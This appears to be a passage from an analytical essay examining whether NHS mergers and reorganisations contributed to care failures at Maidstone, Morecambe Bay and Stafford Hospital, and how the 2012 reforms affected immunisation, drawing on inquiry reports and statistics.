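Two trusts whose main hospitals were 18 miles apart merged to form the Maidstone trust in April 2000, five and a half years before the first outbreak. If mergers set a trust back by 18 months to two and a half years, as Fulop's interviewees in London reported, Maidstone should have recovered by about the end of 2002. But in December 2002 inspectors told it to improve infection control and worried about how quickly its managers were leaving.

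The trust then kept changing its own structure. Its infection control committee originally reported to a clinical governance committee, which the infection control doctor attended. In March 2004 the trust moved it under a different committee that the doctor did not belong to. The director of infection prevention and control could have represented infection control there, but he attended only three of that committee's meetings between 2004 and 2006 and had no deputy. He was also the director of nursing and the executive in charge of governance and risk. Colleagues told the Healthcare Commission he was hard-working but overloaded.

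Another group reviewed serious incidents and other risks to patients. It stopped meeting after January 2006, and it was unclear who took over its work. That month, the director told the board that C. difficile was improving, when at least 38 patients had it.

These are good examples of unclear responsibility, but they explain only part of what happened. The safety group was still meeting when the first outbreak began, so its closure cannot be why the trust missed it. The trust said it missed the outbreak because its leading infection control nurse fell ill in the summer of 2005 and retired that October, and because staff entered data late. Relying on one nurse to spot outbreaks puts a hospital at risk even if it is never reorganised.

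Senior managers also changed often. Five people served as director or acting director of finance in four years, and the top operations job changed at least six times. Some clinical staff had worked under four or five managers in as many years. The Healthcare Commission concluded that this turnover, together with repeated structural changes over three or four years, had prevented managers from settling into their roles and concentrating on the key issues. This is the Commission's plainest statement that reorganisation did damage, and it refers to changes inside the trust several years after the merger. Some of the turnover had a good reason, because an inquiry in 2003 had found that managers were deliberately misreporting waiting times. Most of the turnover came after a new chief executive arrived in November 2003.

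### What else occupied the board

The board's minutes were mostly about money, national targets, a new privately financed hospital and plans to move services between sites. The executive team rarely discussed the quality of care, and discussed infection control only after it knew that an investigation was coming. Senior staff told investigators how much work the merger had created. This may be true, but they also had a motive to blame the merger.

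Shortages and targets had a more direct effect on how the infection spread, as the table shows.

| Factor | What the Healthcare Commission found | Part it played in the outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing | Posts fell from 1,458 to 1,355 in three years, though beds fell too; spending ran about £6 million a year under budget | Rushed nurses skipped hand-washing and cleaning |
| Beds | Medical wards were over 90% full; the trust cut beds before admissions had fallen | Staff had less time to clean, and opened overflow wards with poor washing facilities |
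| Four-hour limit on waits in emergency departments | Staff moved patients to unsuitable wards to meet it | Moving patients can spread infection |
| Clinical care | Doctors prescribed antibiotics that made the infection more likely, and often reviewed patients too seldom | Some patients caught it who should have recovered from their original illness |
| Internal restructuring | Committees, roles and managers kept changing | Managers could not concentrate on the key issues |
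| The merger of 2000 | It left a "challenging agenda" | It took up managers' time; no separate link to the infections |

The merger may have made some of the other problems worse. Merged hospitals elsewhere tended to run larger deficits, and a deficit can lead to fewer nurses. But the Healthcare Commission did not trace Maidstone's shortages to its merger. Infections had also fallen by September 2006, under the same chief executive and before the trust introduced another governance structure in January 2007. Once staff knew about the outbreak, they could control it without a new structure.

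A national reorganisation had a clearer effect on the bodies outside the trust. The government had set up the Health Protection Agency in 2003, and the agency's local units advised hospitals on infections. The primary care trusts that paid for Maidstone's services monitored patient numbers and costs, and believed infection control was the local unit's responsibility. The unit thought its job was to support hospitals, not supervise them. The strategic health authority concentrated on MRSA, another hospital infection, because it had a national target. The Healthcare Commission attributed some of this confusion to the creation of the agency.

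Available national surveillance figures had put Maidstone in the worst quarter of trusts for C. difficile since January 2004, yet nobody at the trust or in the local health service realised that its rate was high. The Healthcare Commission was also part of the oversight system. In May 2006, a few weeks after it reported the second outbreak, the trust declared in the Commission's annual check that it met the national standard for infection control.

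### Are mergers common among trusts that fail?

A year before the Maidstone report, the Healthcare Commission had investigated outbreaks of the same infection at Stoke Mandeville Hospital in Buckinghamshire. Both trusts had been through difficult mergers, were preoccupied with money, and were planning to move services and build with private finance. Both also had too few nurses and single rooms. The Commission thought these similarities were unlikely to be a coincidence. Coincidence is quite plausible for the mergers, though, because about half of England's acute hospitals merged between 1997 and 2006. Two chosen at random would both have merged roughly one time in four.

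In February 2008 the Commission's review *Learning from investigations* looked for common factors across its investigations. Public Finance's *Leadership is key to NHS success* (2008) reported that there had been 14 since August 2004, and that poor leadership was common where boards were concentrating on something else, such as a merger. A passage reproduced in the TaxPayers' Alliance's *The Healthcare Commission reports on NHS Trust failure* warned that boards were prone to being "consumed by the business of healthcare", which meant mergers, moving services, deficits and targets, and described frequent changes of senior staff at the trusts. Digital Health's *Trusts urged to ensure data informs decisions* (2008) reported the review's finding that some large trusts had no adequate way of telling the board about problems on the wards.

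The Commission made a modest claim about mergers. It said in its press release, carried by WiredGov (2008), that "some boards" had focused on mergers or targets at the expense of their other work. On this account, a merger is one of several things that can distract a board, and a deficit could distract a board with no merger just as much.

Its predecessor, the Commission for Health Improvement, had reached a similar conclusion from 11 investigations between 2000 and 2003. These trusts commonly had a recent merger or other significant organisational change, inadequate leadership and serious financial worries. Eight of the 11 had staffing shortages, poor teamwork, weak risk management and poor incident reporting all at once.

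Neither list of common factors can show that mergers make failure more likely, because neither compares the failed trusts with those that did not fail, many of which had also merged. The reviews are better evidence of how a merger could do harm, because the investigators had read the minutes of what boards discussed while care got worse.

### The maternity unit at Furness General

The Morecambe Bay board heard little about the maternity unit until late 2008. *The Report of the Morecambe Bay Investigation* (Kirkup, 2015) describes what went wrong there between January 2004 and June 2013. Kirkup's panel reviewed 233 pregnancies, including every stillbirth and every death of a mother or newborn baby in the trust, and examined 63 of them in full. At Furness General it found 20 cases with significant or major failures of care, in which three mothers and 16 babies died. The panel would have expected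 different care to save one of the mothers and 11 of the babies.

Kirkup's explanation for the deaths was mainly clinical, and the merger was not among the main causes he gave. Some midwives and doctors lacked basic skills. Midwives, obstetricians and paediatricians got on so badly that they failed to share important information about patients. A small group of midwives pursued natural childbirth even when it was dangerous, and the hospital accepted high-risk births it was not equipped for. When something went wrong, the unit's own investigation was usually superficial and protected the midwives.

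The same board also ran the Royal Lancaster Infirmary, where serious failures of this kind were about a quarter as common. The government's press release, *Morecambe Bay Investigation report published*, said that serious concerns about clinical practice were confined to Furness General. Factors that affected both hospitals, such as the merger or a preoccupied board, cannot by themselves explain why maternity care broke down at only one.

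Running several sites made the problems harder to see. The doctor in charge of paediatrics was mostly based in Lancaster and had less opportunity to observe the Furness unit. But Kirkup put most of the blame on people who worked in or managed the unit, who could see its problems but did not tell the board. He thought the trust's arrangements for checking clinical quality were poor, but little different from those of many other trusts at the time.

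### Where the warnings went

The unit had five serious incidents in 2008. In the last of them, a newborn baby named Joshua Titcombe died of an infection that staff missed for almost 24 hours despite clear signs. His father, James Titcombe, complained, and over the next two years several outside bodies learned that something might be wrong.

These bodies were changing at the time. In April 2009 the Care Quality Commission (CQC) had replaced the Healthcare Commission, combining regulation of the NHS and social care. On the same date, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates complaints that the NHS has not resolved, took over an extra stage of the complaints process. The trust was also applying to become a foundation trust, which would move it from supervision by the strategic health authority to supervision by Monitor, the regulator for foundation trusts. The table traces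 the main warnings as Kirkup reconstructed them.

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | An obstetrician writes to senior colleagues that a stillbirth resembles a death in 2004 and that more will follow | Nobody replies |
| February–May 2009 | The trust has to list its serious incidents for Monitor, including five in maternity | Monitor asks the health authority and the CQC, neither of which knew of all five, and suspends the application |
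| Mid-2009 | The CQC's regional team refers the incidents to its central investigators | They decline after seeing little more than the causes of death |
| Mid-2009 | A nurse at the health authority suggests an outside review of whether the incidents are connected | The trust tells the reviewer, Pauline Fielding, not to reinvestigate them; her report calls them coincidental anyway |
| August–September 2009 | The Ombudsman sees signs of wider problems in James Titcombe's complaint and raises them with the CQC | The Ombudsman does not investigate, expecting the CQC to act; a CQC director later treats that decision as reassuring |
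| April 2010 | The CQC has to decide whether to register the trust, and on what terms | It sets no conditions, and Monitor grants foundation status in September |

Kirkup concluded from his interviews that the organisational changes had confused roles and responsibilities, and that organisational memory had been lost as people left. He added that some staff in the new bodies were struggling with work their careers had not prepared them for. He included the management of organisational change among his 44 recommendations. His general conclusion is easier to accept than any single example, because at most stages something else was also wrong.

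Until September 2006, one primary care trust commissioned most of the hospital trust's services. After the national reorganisation that autumn there were two, one paying for most care in Lancaster and the other for most care at Furness, and neither would let the other take the lead. This must have made it harder to see the hospital trust as a whole. One reason the health authority did not know about all five incidents was that hospitals reported some only to the commissioners. But Kirkup describes no warning that a single commissioner would have acted on, and the GPs he spoke to had noticed nothing wrong.

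Lack of experience clearly mattered at the CQC. The two senior managers who handled the case in the north-west came from social care and knew little about the NHS, but they were worried enough to refer it upwards. The central investigator who turned it down had worked at the Healthcare Commission. She thought the incidents formed no pattern because the causes of death differed, and she had no maternity specialist to advise her. The CQC was already planning to close her team, though she did not think this had influenced her decision.

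The investigator recalled that the Healthcare Commission, the old regulator, had received about 600 referrals in five years. It took about half of them to a second stage, where it gathered more information, and fully investigated 19. Kirkup believed that a second stage would have exposed the failures that the five incidents had in common. Going by those averages, a rough guess is that the Commission had an even chance of taking this case to a second stage. The case was more serious than most, which should improve the odds, but the person who rejected it had learned the work at the Commission.

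The CQC's change of mind in early 2010 coincided with a change of regional director, but it was not a clear case of lost organisational memory. In December 2009 the regional director, Alan Jefferson, wrote to James Titcombe that the CQC was determined to use its new registration powers to improve the trust. Jefferson then retired, and Sue McMillan replaced him in February. Within weeks the regional team was reporting only minor concerns. McMillan had been briefed that the five incidents were unconnected and that the trust was dealing with its problems, a mistaken view that the CQC and the health authority already held. Jefferson's retirement could also have happened without any reorganisation of the regulator.

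The CQC was registering 378 trusts at the same time, and imposed conditions on 22. Kirkup decided that the CQC's newness, inexperienced staff and workload did not fully account for such a rapid change. He blamed a "gross breakdown of process and communication" inside the CQC, including the handover between the two directors. In the CQC's *Morecambe Bay Kirkup investigation report publication* (2015), its chief executive repeated an earlier apology for missing opportunities to intervene.

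Applying for foundation status had mixed effects. Monitor's request for a list of incidents first brought all five incidents to the attention of outside regulators, so in this instance a reorganisation helped to expose the danger. But the application would restart only if the CQC reported no more than minor concerns, and getting that assessment became one of the trust's main aims. Morecambe Bay also did not have to pass the new quality check that the Department of Health had introduced after the scandal at Stafford Hospital, because Monitor had deferred the trust's application rather than rejected it.

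The treatment of Fielding's report shows why investigators should be careful with claims that managers were too busy. Despite its remark about coincidence, the report described dysfunctional teamwork in the maternity service. Fielding submitted it in March 2010 and the trust had a final version by August, but the CQC and Monitor did not receive it until April 2011. The chief executive, Tony Halsall, said it had got lost while regulators were asking for hundreds of documents. Kirkup accepted that the trust was fairly small and had too few managers for everything it had taken on, but he concluded that, on the balance of probability, there had been some deliberate suppression.

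He did not blame reorganisation for the health authority's mistakes. The authority was good at encouraging hospitals to improve but weak at confronting those in serious trouble, and none of its senior staff checked whether Fielding had examined the incidents. The Ombudsman's office later upheld a complaint by a baby's father about how the authority had investigated events at the trust.

Most of the warnings at Morecambe Bay reached somebody who could act on them. Monitor suspended the trust's application, and the CQC at first gave the trust its highest risk rating. The bodies then reassured one another, each relying on checks it believed another had made. Unfamiliar roles probably made this more likely, and the Ombudsman and the CQC were still working out how to divide their shared responsibilities when they discussed the case. But their heads discussed it in a brief conversation that nobody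 minuted, and they later gave Kirkup different accounts of it.

None of these bodies could have prevented the earliest deaths, because nobody had told them about the unit. Kirkup counted ten deaths since 2008 that involved serious failures of care, and different care would have been expected to prevent six of them. Quicker action from outside could therefore have prevented at most six deaths, and fewer if any of the six happened before the regulators heard about the unit in 2009.

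## Stafford Hospital and the bodies that were meant to oversee it

Kirkup thought reorganisation had confused the bodies supervising Morecambe Bay, but he identified few warnings that they had clearly missed because of it. Robert Francis, a barrister, chaired two inquiries into a similar failure at Stafford Hospital in the West Midlands and took evidence from the people who had run the supervising bodies. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Inquiry (2010) concentrated on the hospital and its patients. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) examined why so many outside bodies had failed to notice or stop what was happening there between 2005 and 2009.

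### What happened to patients

The Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital, became a foundation trust in February 2008. A month later the Healthcare Commission began to investigate it, because patients had complained and an unusually high proportion of emergency patients were dying. The Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009) covered these patients' whole stay, from arrival to the ward. The press release, which WiredGov carried as *Healthcare Commission highlights “appalling” emergency care at Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009), reported deficiencies at "virtually every stage".

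The hospital had too few nurses and too little equipment. Unqualified receptionists decided how urgently people in the emergency department needed treatment, according to Personnel Today's *Appalling leadership at Mid Staffordshire NHS Trust slammed by watchdog*. Some patients lay in soiled sheets or had no help with eating and drinking. In April 2007 Gillian Astbury, who had diabetes, died after nurses failed to give her insulin.

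Nobody knows how many patients died because of poor care. PharmaTimes' *NHS watchdog slams Staffordshire hospital for ‘appalling’ emergency care* (2009) gave a figure of 400 extra deaths, and four years later Full Fact's *First, do no harm* (2013) repeated one of "up to 1200". Like the stroke studies, estimates of this kind compare actual deaths with the number expected for such patients, usually as a standardised mortality ratio:

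100 × (actual deaths) ÷ (expected deaths)

If, for example, 1,000 patients die when 800 were expected to, the ratio is 125 and there are 200 excess deaths. But the expected number depends on how thoroughly the hospital records its patients' illnesses. If better records raised it to 900, the excess would halve, although the same number of patients had died. Statisticians also base expected deaths on a national average, so many good hospitals have some excess. A hospital with no excess may still have let patients die through neglect.

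Francis gave no death toll in his 2013 letter to the health secretary. In the second volume of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), he accepted that experts disagreed about mortality ratios, but thought a high ratio should still have led somebody to read patients' notes and talk to the families of those who had died, since poor care might explain part of it. Officials used the uncertainty as a reason to do neither. *Data blindness* (Whitfield, 2009) described a trust bogged down in disputes about how it had recorded diagnoses while almost wilfully ignoring complaints. The regional authority looked for flaws in the statistical method.

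### The mergers of 2006

In 2005 the hospital answered to the Shropshire and Staffordshire Strategic Health Authority, one of 28 regional authorities. That July the government announced that primary care trusts, the local commissioners, would take over much of the monitoring of hospitals. It also wanted every hospital trust to have the chance to become a foundation trust by 2008, and the regional authorities did not supervise foundation trusts. The authorities would therefore have less work and need fewer staff.

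In summer 2006 three authorities merged into the West Midlands Strategic Health Authority, which had to cut their combined staff by 60%, to 75 people, although much of the work remained. It had 1.3 staff for each of the 57 NHS organisations it supervised. That was half the ratio at the Shropshire and Staffordshire authority, one of the three, which had had about 47 staff for 18 organisations, or 2.6 each. The new authority also inherited a £37 million deficit and was still making people redundant in 2007.

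At about the same time, the region's 30 primary care trusts were merged into 17. Francis found that the regional authority stepped back from monitoring hospitals before the new trusts were ready to take over. The authority was developing ways for the trusts to measure patient safety, but this work took longer than planned, and the trusts had few other means of checking on a hospital. For a time, the authority and the trusts could each believe that the other was monitoring Stafford.

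Cynthia Bower, who ran the new regional authority, told the inquiry that she knew of no formal handover meetings with the authorities it replaced. The transition team setting up the new organisation did not concentrate on passing on what the old ones knew. Bower assumed that anybody with concerns about a trust would mention them, and in several cases people did, but nobody mentioned Stafford.

The handover on clinical matters was especially thin. Rashmi Shukla became the new authority's medical director in July 2006 and received two short documents from Paulette Myers, who had been in charge of clinical governance (the checking of clinical quality) at the old authority. One seems to have been an unfinished draft, and both contained little about individual hospitals. Myers wrote that she was struggling to chase hospitals for reports on serious incidents because everyone else in her team had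 left. She told the inquiry that other documents had existed, but Shukla apparently never received them.

David Nicholson, who managed the merger and later became chief executive of the NHS, said most of the people carrying out the changes did not know whether they would have a job afterwards. He had taken steps to preserve organisational memory but accepted that they had not concentrated enough on the quality of care.

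However, a good handover would probably not have helped Stafford. Francis thought even the best system was unlikely to have passed on a clear concern about the trust, because the old authority had no such concern.

The authority had plenty of reason to be concerned. In January 2002 the Commission for Health Improvement had called for urgent action at Stafford, where staff told its inspectors that a shortage of nurses was affecting care. Two years later the authority did not know whether the trust had dealt with the inspectors' criticisms. Myers raised the question in a briefing for the authority's annual review of the trust, but left out staffing, which was another director's responsibility. The trust had also failed to submit its latest plan for improving clinical governance. At the review, the authority's board accepted superficial assurances of progress, and nobody asked about nurses.

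The authority's other methods were unlikely to reveal poor care. Its performance team mostly compared the trusts' own figures with national targets, few of which concerned safety. The targets also changed. Of the measures it used in 2004/05, only emergency department waiting times remained the following year, so it could not have followed most of them long enough to see a trend.

Much of what the authority should have known about Stafford had therefore disappeared before the 2006 merger. An earlier reorganisation may have contributed, since the authority took up its duties in October 2002, nine months after the inspectors reported. Myers joined later and did not know what anyone had said about the report at the time. But the authority's chairman, Mike Brereton, told the inquiry that the authority had known about the nursing shortages. He had seen the same problem at other hospitals and did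 not think Stafford stood out.

### A succession of regulators

The Commission for Health Improvement lasted from 2000 to 2004. Liam Donaldson, then the government's chief medical officer, told the inquiry that ministers abolished it largely because hospital chief executives complained that constant inspections left them little time for anything else. Ian Kennedy, who chaired its successor, the Healthcare Commission, believed that politicians had found it too independent.

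Kennedy had earlier led the inquiry into the Bristol heart surgery deaths, and had recommended that one organisation regulate hospitals. While he was preparing to launch the Healthcare Commission, he learned that other officials were creating Monitor to regulate foundation trusts. He thought the two groups of officials had not been talking to each other. As a result, the Healthcare Commission could investigate a foundation trust but had to persuade Monitor to intervene.

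This division had consequences at Stafford. During its year-long investigation, the Healthcare Commission told other bodies about some of its concerns but never recommended immediate intervention. On 3 March 2009, Monitor used its formal powers to appoint an interim chair and order the appointment of an interim chief executive. In Francis's view, patients had remained at risk without adequate intervention until the investigation was over. A single regulator might also have waited for the investigators to finish, but it would not have needed to convince another body to act.

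The Healthcare Commission had missed several earlier signs, mostly because of its methods. Its annual check relied heavily on trusts' own declarations that they met national standards. In 2006 an auditor told it that governance at Stafford was "non-existent", and one of its local officials reported an auditor's concern that the trust's declaration was inaccurate, but the Commission accepted the trust's assurances that things were improving. When it inspected hygiene in January 2007, it did not look at the areas where patients were treated. By the time of the public inquiry, nobody could find the full report of that visit.

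In July 2007 the Commission reviewed the trust because of poor results on several measures, including death rates. The reviewers read documents to see whether the trust had proper systems, but did not check what was happening on the wards or ask about the deaths. The trust passed. Under the Commission's rules, its earlier poor results then counted for less in the next annual check, so the Commission lost some organisational memory without being reorganised.

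Replacing the old regulator also had some benefits. Shortly after that review, the Healthcare Commission's new programme for detecting unusual death rates flagged Stafford. Francis judged that the specialist team investigated it well. But the Commission published the findings only two weeks before it closed and the Care Quality Commission took over, so it had almost no time to make sure that anything changed.

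### Who spoke for patients

Until 2003, community health councils represented patients and helped them to complain. The government then split these jobs. Volunteer patient forums, one for each trust, represented patients, and a separate advocacy service helped with complaints, so the people who visited a hospital on patients' behalf might no longer see the complaints about it. In April 2008, local involvement networks replaced the forums.

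Stafford's forum seems to have reassured the regulator. After a complaint about hygiene in 2006, a Healthcare Commission official attended one of its meetings and concluded that the situation had improved. Francis found no sign that the Commission then watched for similar complaints. He also wrote that the public involvement groups had detected no systemic failings at the hospital.

Bower told the new regional authority's board in July 2006 that the NHS in the region would be an advocate for patients and citizens rather than for NHS organisations. But the authority designed its patient surveys for regional planning, and they were not sensitive enough to show poor care at a single hospital.

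Julie Bailey and others campaigned through Cure the NHS, and Francis thought the truth had come out mainly because patients and families kept complaining. A community health council might have brought these complaints together sooner, although such councils existed throughout the Bristol scandal and did not stop it. The change in 2008 cannot explain why nobody noticed the failures at Stafford, because the Healthcare Commission was already investigating when the new networks began, but it could have deprived patients of support during the investigation.

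### Nurses, targets and the trust's board

Francis mainly blamed the trust's board, which he said had not listened enough to patients and staff and had tolerated poor standards. He thought this was partly because the board was focused on waiting-time targets, its finances and its application for foundation trust status. Applicants had to show that their finances were sound, and spending less on nurses was one way to improve them. Having too few nurses in an emergency department, in turn, made it harder to meet the four-hour limit on waits.

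The shortage of nurses is the most direct explanation for the neglect on the wards. Inspectors reported the shortage in January 2002, before foundation trusts existed, so it cannot have begun with the application for foundation status. The application could still have made the shortage worse or given the board a reason not to spend money on more nurses. The regional authority treated staffing as a financial matter, and Bower told the inquiry that safe staffing was the trust's responsibility. Francis acknowledged that there was no generally accepted way to calculate how many nurses a hospital needed, but he did not think this excused officials from asking whether a known shortage was dangerous.

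The authority made matters worse by pressing trusts to meet the target for emergency waits without asking why they were missing it. At Stafford the reasons included too few staff and poor leadership, so a proper answer would have revealed some of the danger. Francis did not object to targets in principle and doubted that abolishing them would solve the problem, since officials could become just as preoccupied with any other measure.

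The hospital's culture helps to explain why outsiders heard so little from its staff. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary who set up the public inquiry, said earlier reports had found that staff were afraid to raise concerns, the board was secretive, and bullying prevented people from doing their jobs properly. Outside bodies still received warnings, and fear among the staff does not explain how those bodies handled them.

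Hospitals across England faced the same targets and national reorganisations, and many also applied for foundation status, so these pressures alone cannot explain why care became so bad at Stafford. Its weak board and long shortage of nurses explain that better. Reorganisation is more relevant to why the failure lasted so long.

### Would anyone have noticed sooner?

In his letter to the health secretary, Francis listed eight reasons why the warning signs had not alerted the system. One was that, until recently, people had not appreciated how repeated reorganisation at several levels could cause a "disruptive loss of corporate memory and focus". Most of the other seven concern culture, standards and communication. He also told the health secretary that the remedy did not require another fundamental reorganisation.

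He was more explicit about the regional authority, writing that the 2006 changes had made it easier for poor performance to go unnoticed. Nobody appears to have assessed the risk to patients beforehand (he later recommended that ministers do so). But he concluded that neither gaps between organisations nor a lack of resources had prevented the authority from seeing that something was seriously wrong at Stafford. He blamed a culture in which officials trusted hospital boards without demanding evidence and were quicker to defend hospitals than to consider whether criticism was justified. These findings are compatible, since the mergers could have made Stafford easier to overlook even if officials would probably have overlooked it anyway.

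The table lists the main warnings after the mergers began. The last column is a judgment, based on the evidence Francis collected, about what would probably have happened.

| Warning | Response | Would it have got further without the mergers? |
|---|---|---|
| 2006: reviewers find serious problems in children's care, some similar to those inspectors found in 2002 | The new regional authority does not follow them up, and its chair never hears of them | Possibly, since nobody had settled who was responsible for acting on such reviews |
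| February 2007: regulators meet to compare their concerns about trusts | The regional authority sends nobody, and the Healthcare Commission does not learn of the children's review | Possibly, since the authority had few staff |
| 2007: the trust reports Gillian Astbury's death as a serious incident | Nobody at the regional authority seems to have read the report or seen its significance | Quite possibly |
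| 2007: published figures show a high death rate | The regional authority questions the method and commissions research into it | Probably not |

Astbury's death is the warning most likely to have been missed because of the mergers. The old authority required trusts to report a serious incident within 24 hours. Its chief executive was told immediately, Myers or her deputy considered the first report, and the trust had 40 days to send a full analysis of the causes. The new authority had a reasonable system on paper, but Francis found that it was failing to deal properly with thousands of incident reports from across the region. He thought this might be partly because it had so few staff.

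If Myers's team had still been there, somebody would probably have read the report on Astbury, and an outside review could have begun in the summer of 2007, about nine months before the Healthcare Commission's investigation. But reading it might have led only to a meeting, judging by what happened after the team read the findings of a 2003 review of children's services at Stafford. The reviewers had found that nobody assessed how urgent children's cases were if they came by their own transport, and that only half of the senior and middle-grade emergency doctors were trained in life support for children. Myers raised these problems with the trust, whose director of nursing in effect refused to accept some of them. The two women agreed to meet in August 2004, but nobody has found a record of the meeting and Myers could not remember its outcome.

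The authority's response to the death rates is harder to blame on the mergers. It had time to commission research, and after the Healthcare Commission's report on Maidstone it campaigned hard to reduce infections in the region's hospitals. Francis believed the authority could have arranged an investigation at Stafford if its officials had thought one necessary. There was even reason to expect the merger to help, because Nicholson and Bower came from the Birmingham and the Black Country authority, which Nicholson described as more willing to intervene than the one that had supervised Stafford.

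Even without the 2006 mergers, the failure would therefore probably have lasted into 2007 at least, and earlier discovery would most likely have shortened it by months rather than years. The single regulator that Kennedy wanted, which would also have required a reorganisation, might have helped patients as much if it had used its powers soon after the investigation began in March 2008.

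## The 2012 reorganisation of the English NHS

When Francis published his second report in February 2013, the NHS was less than two months away from another reorganisation. Parliament had passed the Health and Social Care Act in March 2012, and most of the changes took effect on 1 April 2013. The Act did not apply in Scotland, so researchers have compared England with Scotland. Others have studied a single service, immunisation, through the change.

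### What the Act changed

Andrew Lansley, who became health secretary in 2010, wanted GPs to control most of the money for local care, patients to have more say and ministers to have less. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 abolished the primary care trusts and strategic health authorities, and 211 clinical commissioning groups took over most local commissioning. NHS England supervised these groups and paid for GP services and specialised treatment itself. It was legally independent. According to *The World's Biggest Quango* (Timmins, 2018), the aim was to put some distance between politicians and the service.

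Local councils took over much of public health. A new agency, Public Health England, absorbed the Health Protection Agency, whose creation ten years earlier had added to the confusion over infection control at Maidstone. The BMA, the doctors' union, complained in *Reforms to the NHS* (2025) that the commissioning groups and the councils did not cover the same areas, which made it harder for them to work together.

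According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the transition to the reformed health system* (2013), more than 170 organisations closed and more than 240 opened. Parliament took longer than expected to pass the Act, so officials had to finish the work in about a year. Many people did their old job while helping to set up a new body. The closing bodies had national guidance on how to hand over their duties for the quality of care. On the first day, 9% of posts were vacant and only half the commissioning groups had full authorisation. The auditors still considered it an achievement that every new body could start work on time.

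### Money and departures

The reorganisation had cost £1.38 billion by March 2015, including £473 million for redundancies, according to a government statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2015). Walshe had predicted far more, £2–3 billion. But the published breakdown does not include the hours that staff took from their ordinary work, the loss most likely to affect patients.

In the three years to March 2013, the NHS made the equivalent of 10,094 full-time staff redundant, about 19% of those employed at the start. Payments averaged £43,095, and those to 44 of the most senior managers averaged £277,273. The health department estimated that about 2,200 of the people who had left by September 2012 were working in the NHS again. The service therefore kept some of their experience, but managers who returned to a different district were little help to the one they had left.

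### Immunisation before and after

Chantler, Lwembe and colleagues (*It's a complex mesh*, 2016) studied how the immunisation programme adapted. Between December 2014 and December 2015 they interviewed 19 national decision-makers and 56 people in three local areas, and observed six meetings of immunisation boards and committees. Some of the team worked at Public Health England, one of the bodies they studied, and colleagues there helped find national interviewees. Few of the nurses who give vaccines had time to take part, so the interviews mainly record managers' experience.

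Before April 2013, a primary care trust ran almost every part of the local programme except the injections themselves.

| Task | Before April 2013 | From April 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning vaccinations | Primary care trust | NHS England, or councils for some school programmes |
| Coordinating the programme | Primary care trust | NHS England |
| Managing vaccine storage and supply | Primary care trust | Public Health England |
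| Promoting vaccination | Primary care trust | Public Health England and councils |
| Training vaccinators | Primary care trust | Health Education England, a national training body |
| Assessing local needs and scrutinising the programme | Primary care trust | Councils |
| Improving quality | Primary care trust | Clinical commissioning groups |
| Keeping children's vaccination records | Primary care trust | Child health departments |
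| Detecting and controlling outbreaks | Health Protection Agency | Public Health England and NHS England |
| Buying vaccines | Department of Health | Public Health England |
| Giving vaccines | GP practices, community trusts and others | No change |

Eight tasks that one trust had done for its area therefore went to six kinds of organisation. New screening and immunisation teams were supposed to coordinate the programme locally. Public Health England employed them, but they worked inside NHS England's local offices and answered to both organisations. The leader of one team said its members did not feel they belonged to either.

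Responsibility had become unclear. Interviewees were unsure who should lead the response to an outbreak, who should vaccinate people or give them preventive drugs, and who should pay. Organisations had different procedures for reporting mistakes, such as a wrongly given vaccine or a failure to keep vaccines cold. Councils had to check that the programme was working but had limited access to the data. Under the operating rules, the new teams had to "facilitate" training for vaccinators, but this wording did not specify who had to provide it or pay for it.

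One member of a screening and immunisation team thought the written rules were perfectly clear but that people were not following them. Both accounts can be true, because an organisation's chart can differ from the organisation its staff believe they work in, as Wall had described.

The changes also scattered the people who knew the programme best. The old trusts had immunisation coordinators and managers who knew which GP practices were falling behind and what was special about their patients. Some moved to councils, where they could no longer run projects to reach unvaccinated families. Others joined the new teams, which covered much larger areas, and a few lost their jobs. The National Audit Office had named immunisation and screening staff at Public Health England as the most important front-line shortage on the new system's first day, and two years later many teams were still understaffed.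 One team member said they were "working blindly" because nobody had time to visit practices and find out what was wrong. Organisational memory survived better at national level, where many leaders kept similar jobs under a new employer.

### How staff repaired the gaps

Much of the repair work was informal. People telephoned former colleagues who now worked elsewhere, and vaccinators kept asking their old advisers for help even when it was no longer the advisers' job. One director of public health asked a former coordinator, now at the council, to keep an eye on immunisation.

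The three areas also rebuilt some formal links. One revived four immunisation committees that had existed before the reorganisation. Another set up a board and asked each council area to agree a plan for raising coverage. This approach worked best where a local immunisation group had survived from before 2013. Some councils saw the work as NHS England's responsibility and resisted, or expected extra money for it. In the third area, one commissioning group paid for a flu vaccination service in nursing homes, and another appointed a nurse to check immunisation in GP surgeries until the funding ran out.

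Each area handled the training problem differently. Staff in one lobbied universities to run courses, those in another hired academics, and practice nurses in the third organised monthly sessions themselves. These arrangements depended on someone being willing to make them, and some other places had no training at all. Local staff were also wary of proposals to reassign responsibilities properly because they did not want another change, and such reluctance can help to keep the faults of the last reorganisation in place.

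The programme took more than two years to settle, which is close to Turner's estimate of at least two years and to the delays that Fulop's interviewees reported after the London mergers. But in 2013 the programme also had the burden of introducing vaccines against rotavirus and shingles and starting to offer flu vaccine to children, which would have kept the old trusts busy too.

The reorganisation brought some improvements. The new teams could spread resources more fairly across a large area, apply the same standards in their contracts and pass on good ideas from one district to another. A national official said that the annual agreement between the health department and NHS England forced them to discuss strategy in a way they had rarely done before.

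### Whether fewer children were vaccinated

Vaccination coverage fell slightly in the first two years. In the official NHS immunisation statistics, the share of infants who completed their main early course of vaccines fell from 94.7% in 2012–13 to 94.3% in 2013–14 and 94.2% in 2014–15. Chantler and colleagues described national coverage in these years as "relatively stable" and credited the diligence of staff. They may be right, but they had not designed their study to test the effect on coverage, so it cannot show whether the reorganisation caused the small fall. Coverage probably also held up because the reorganisation did not disrupt the work of the people giving the vaccines. Practice nurses could keep vaccinating the same families while the managers above them worked out who was in charge.

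A small national fall can also hide large local ones. A drop of ten percentage points in places with a twentieth of the country's children would account for the whole half-point fall. Coverage figures also do not measure how quickly officials respond to an outbreak, where the interviews suggest the danger was greatest.

The surgeon and former health minister Darzi (2024) reported in *Independent Investigation of the National Health Service in England* that fewer children were getting the vaccines they needed. This was eleven years after the reorganisation. By then there had been a pandemic, and the government had cut public health funding by more than a quarter in real terms since 2015. The later fall in vaccination is therefore weak evidence against the 2012 Act.

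### Specialist visits and hospital admissions

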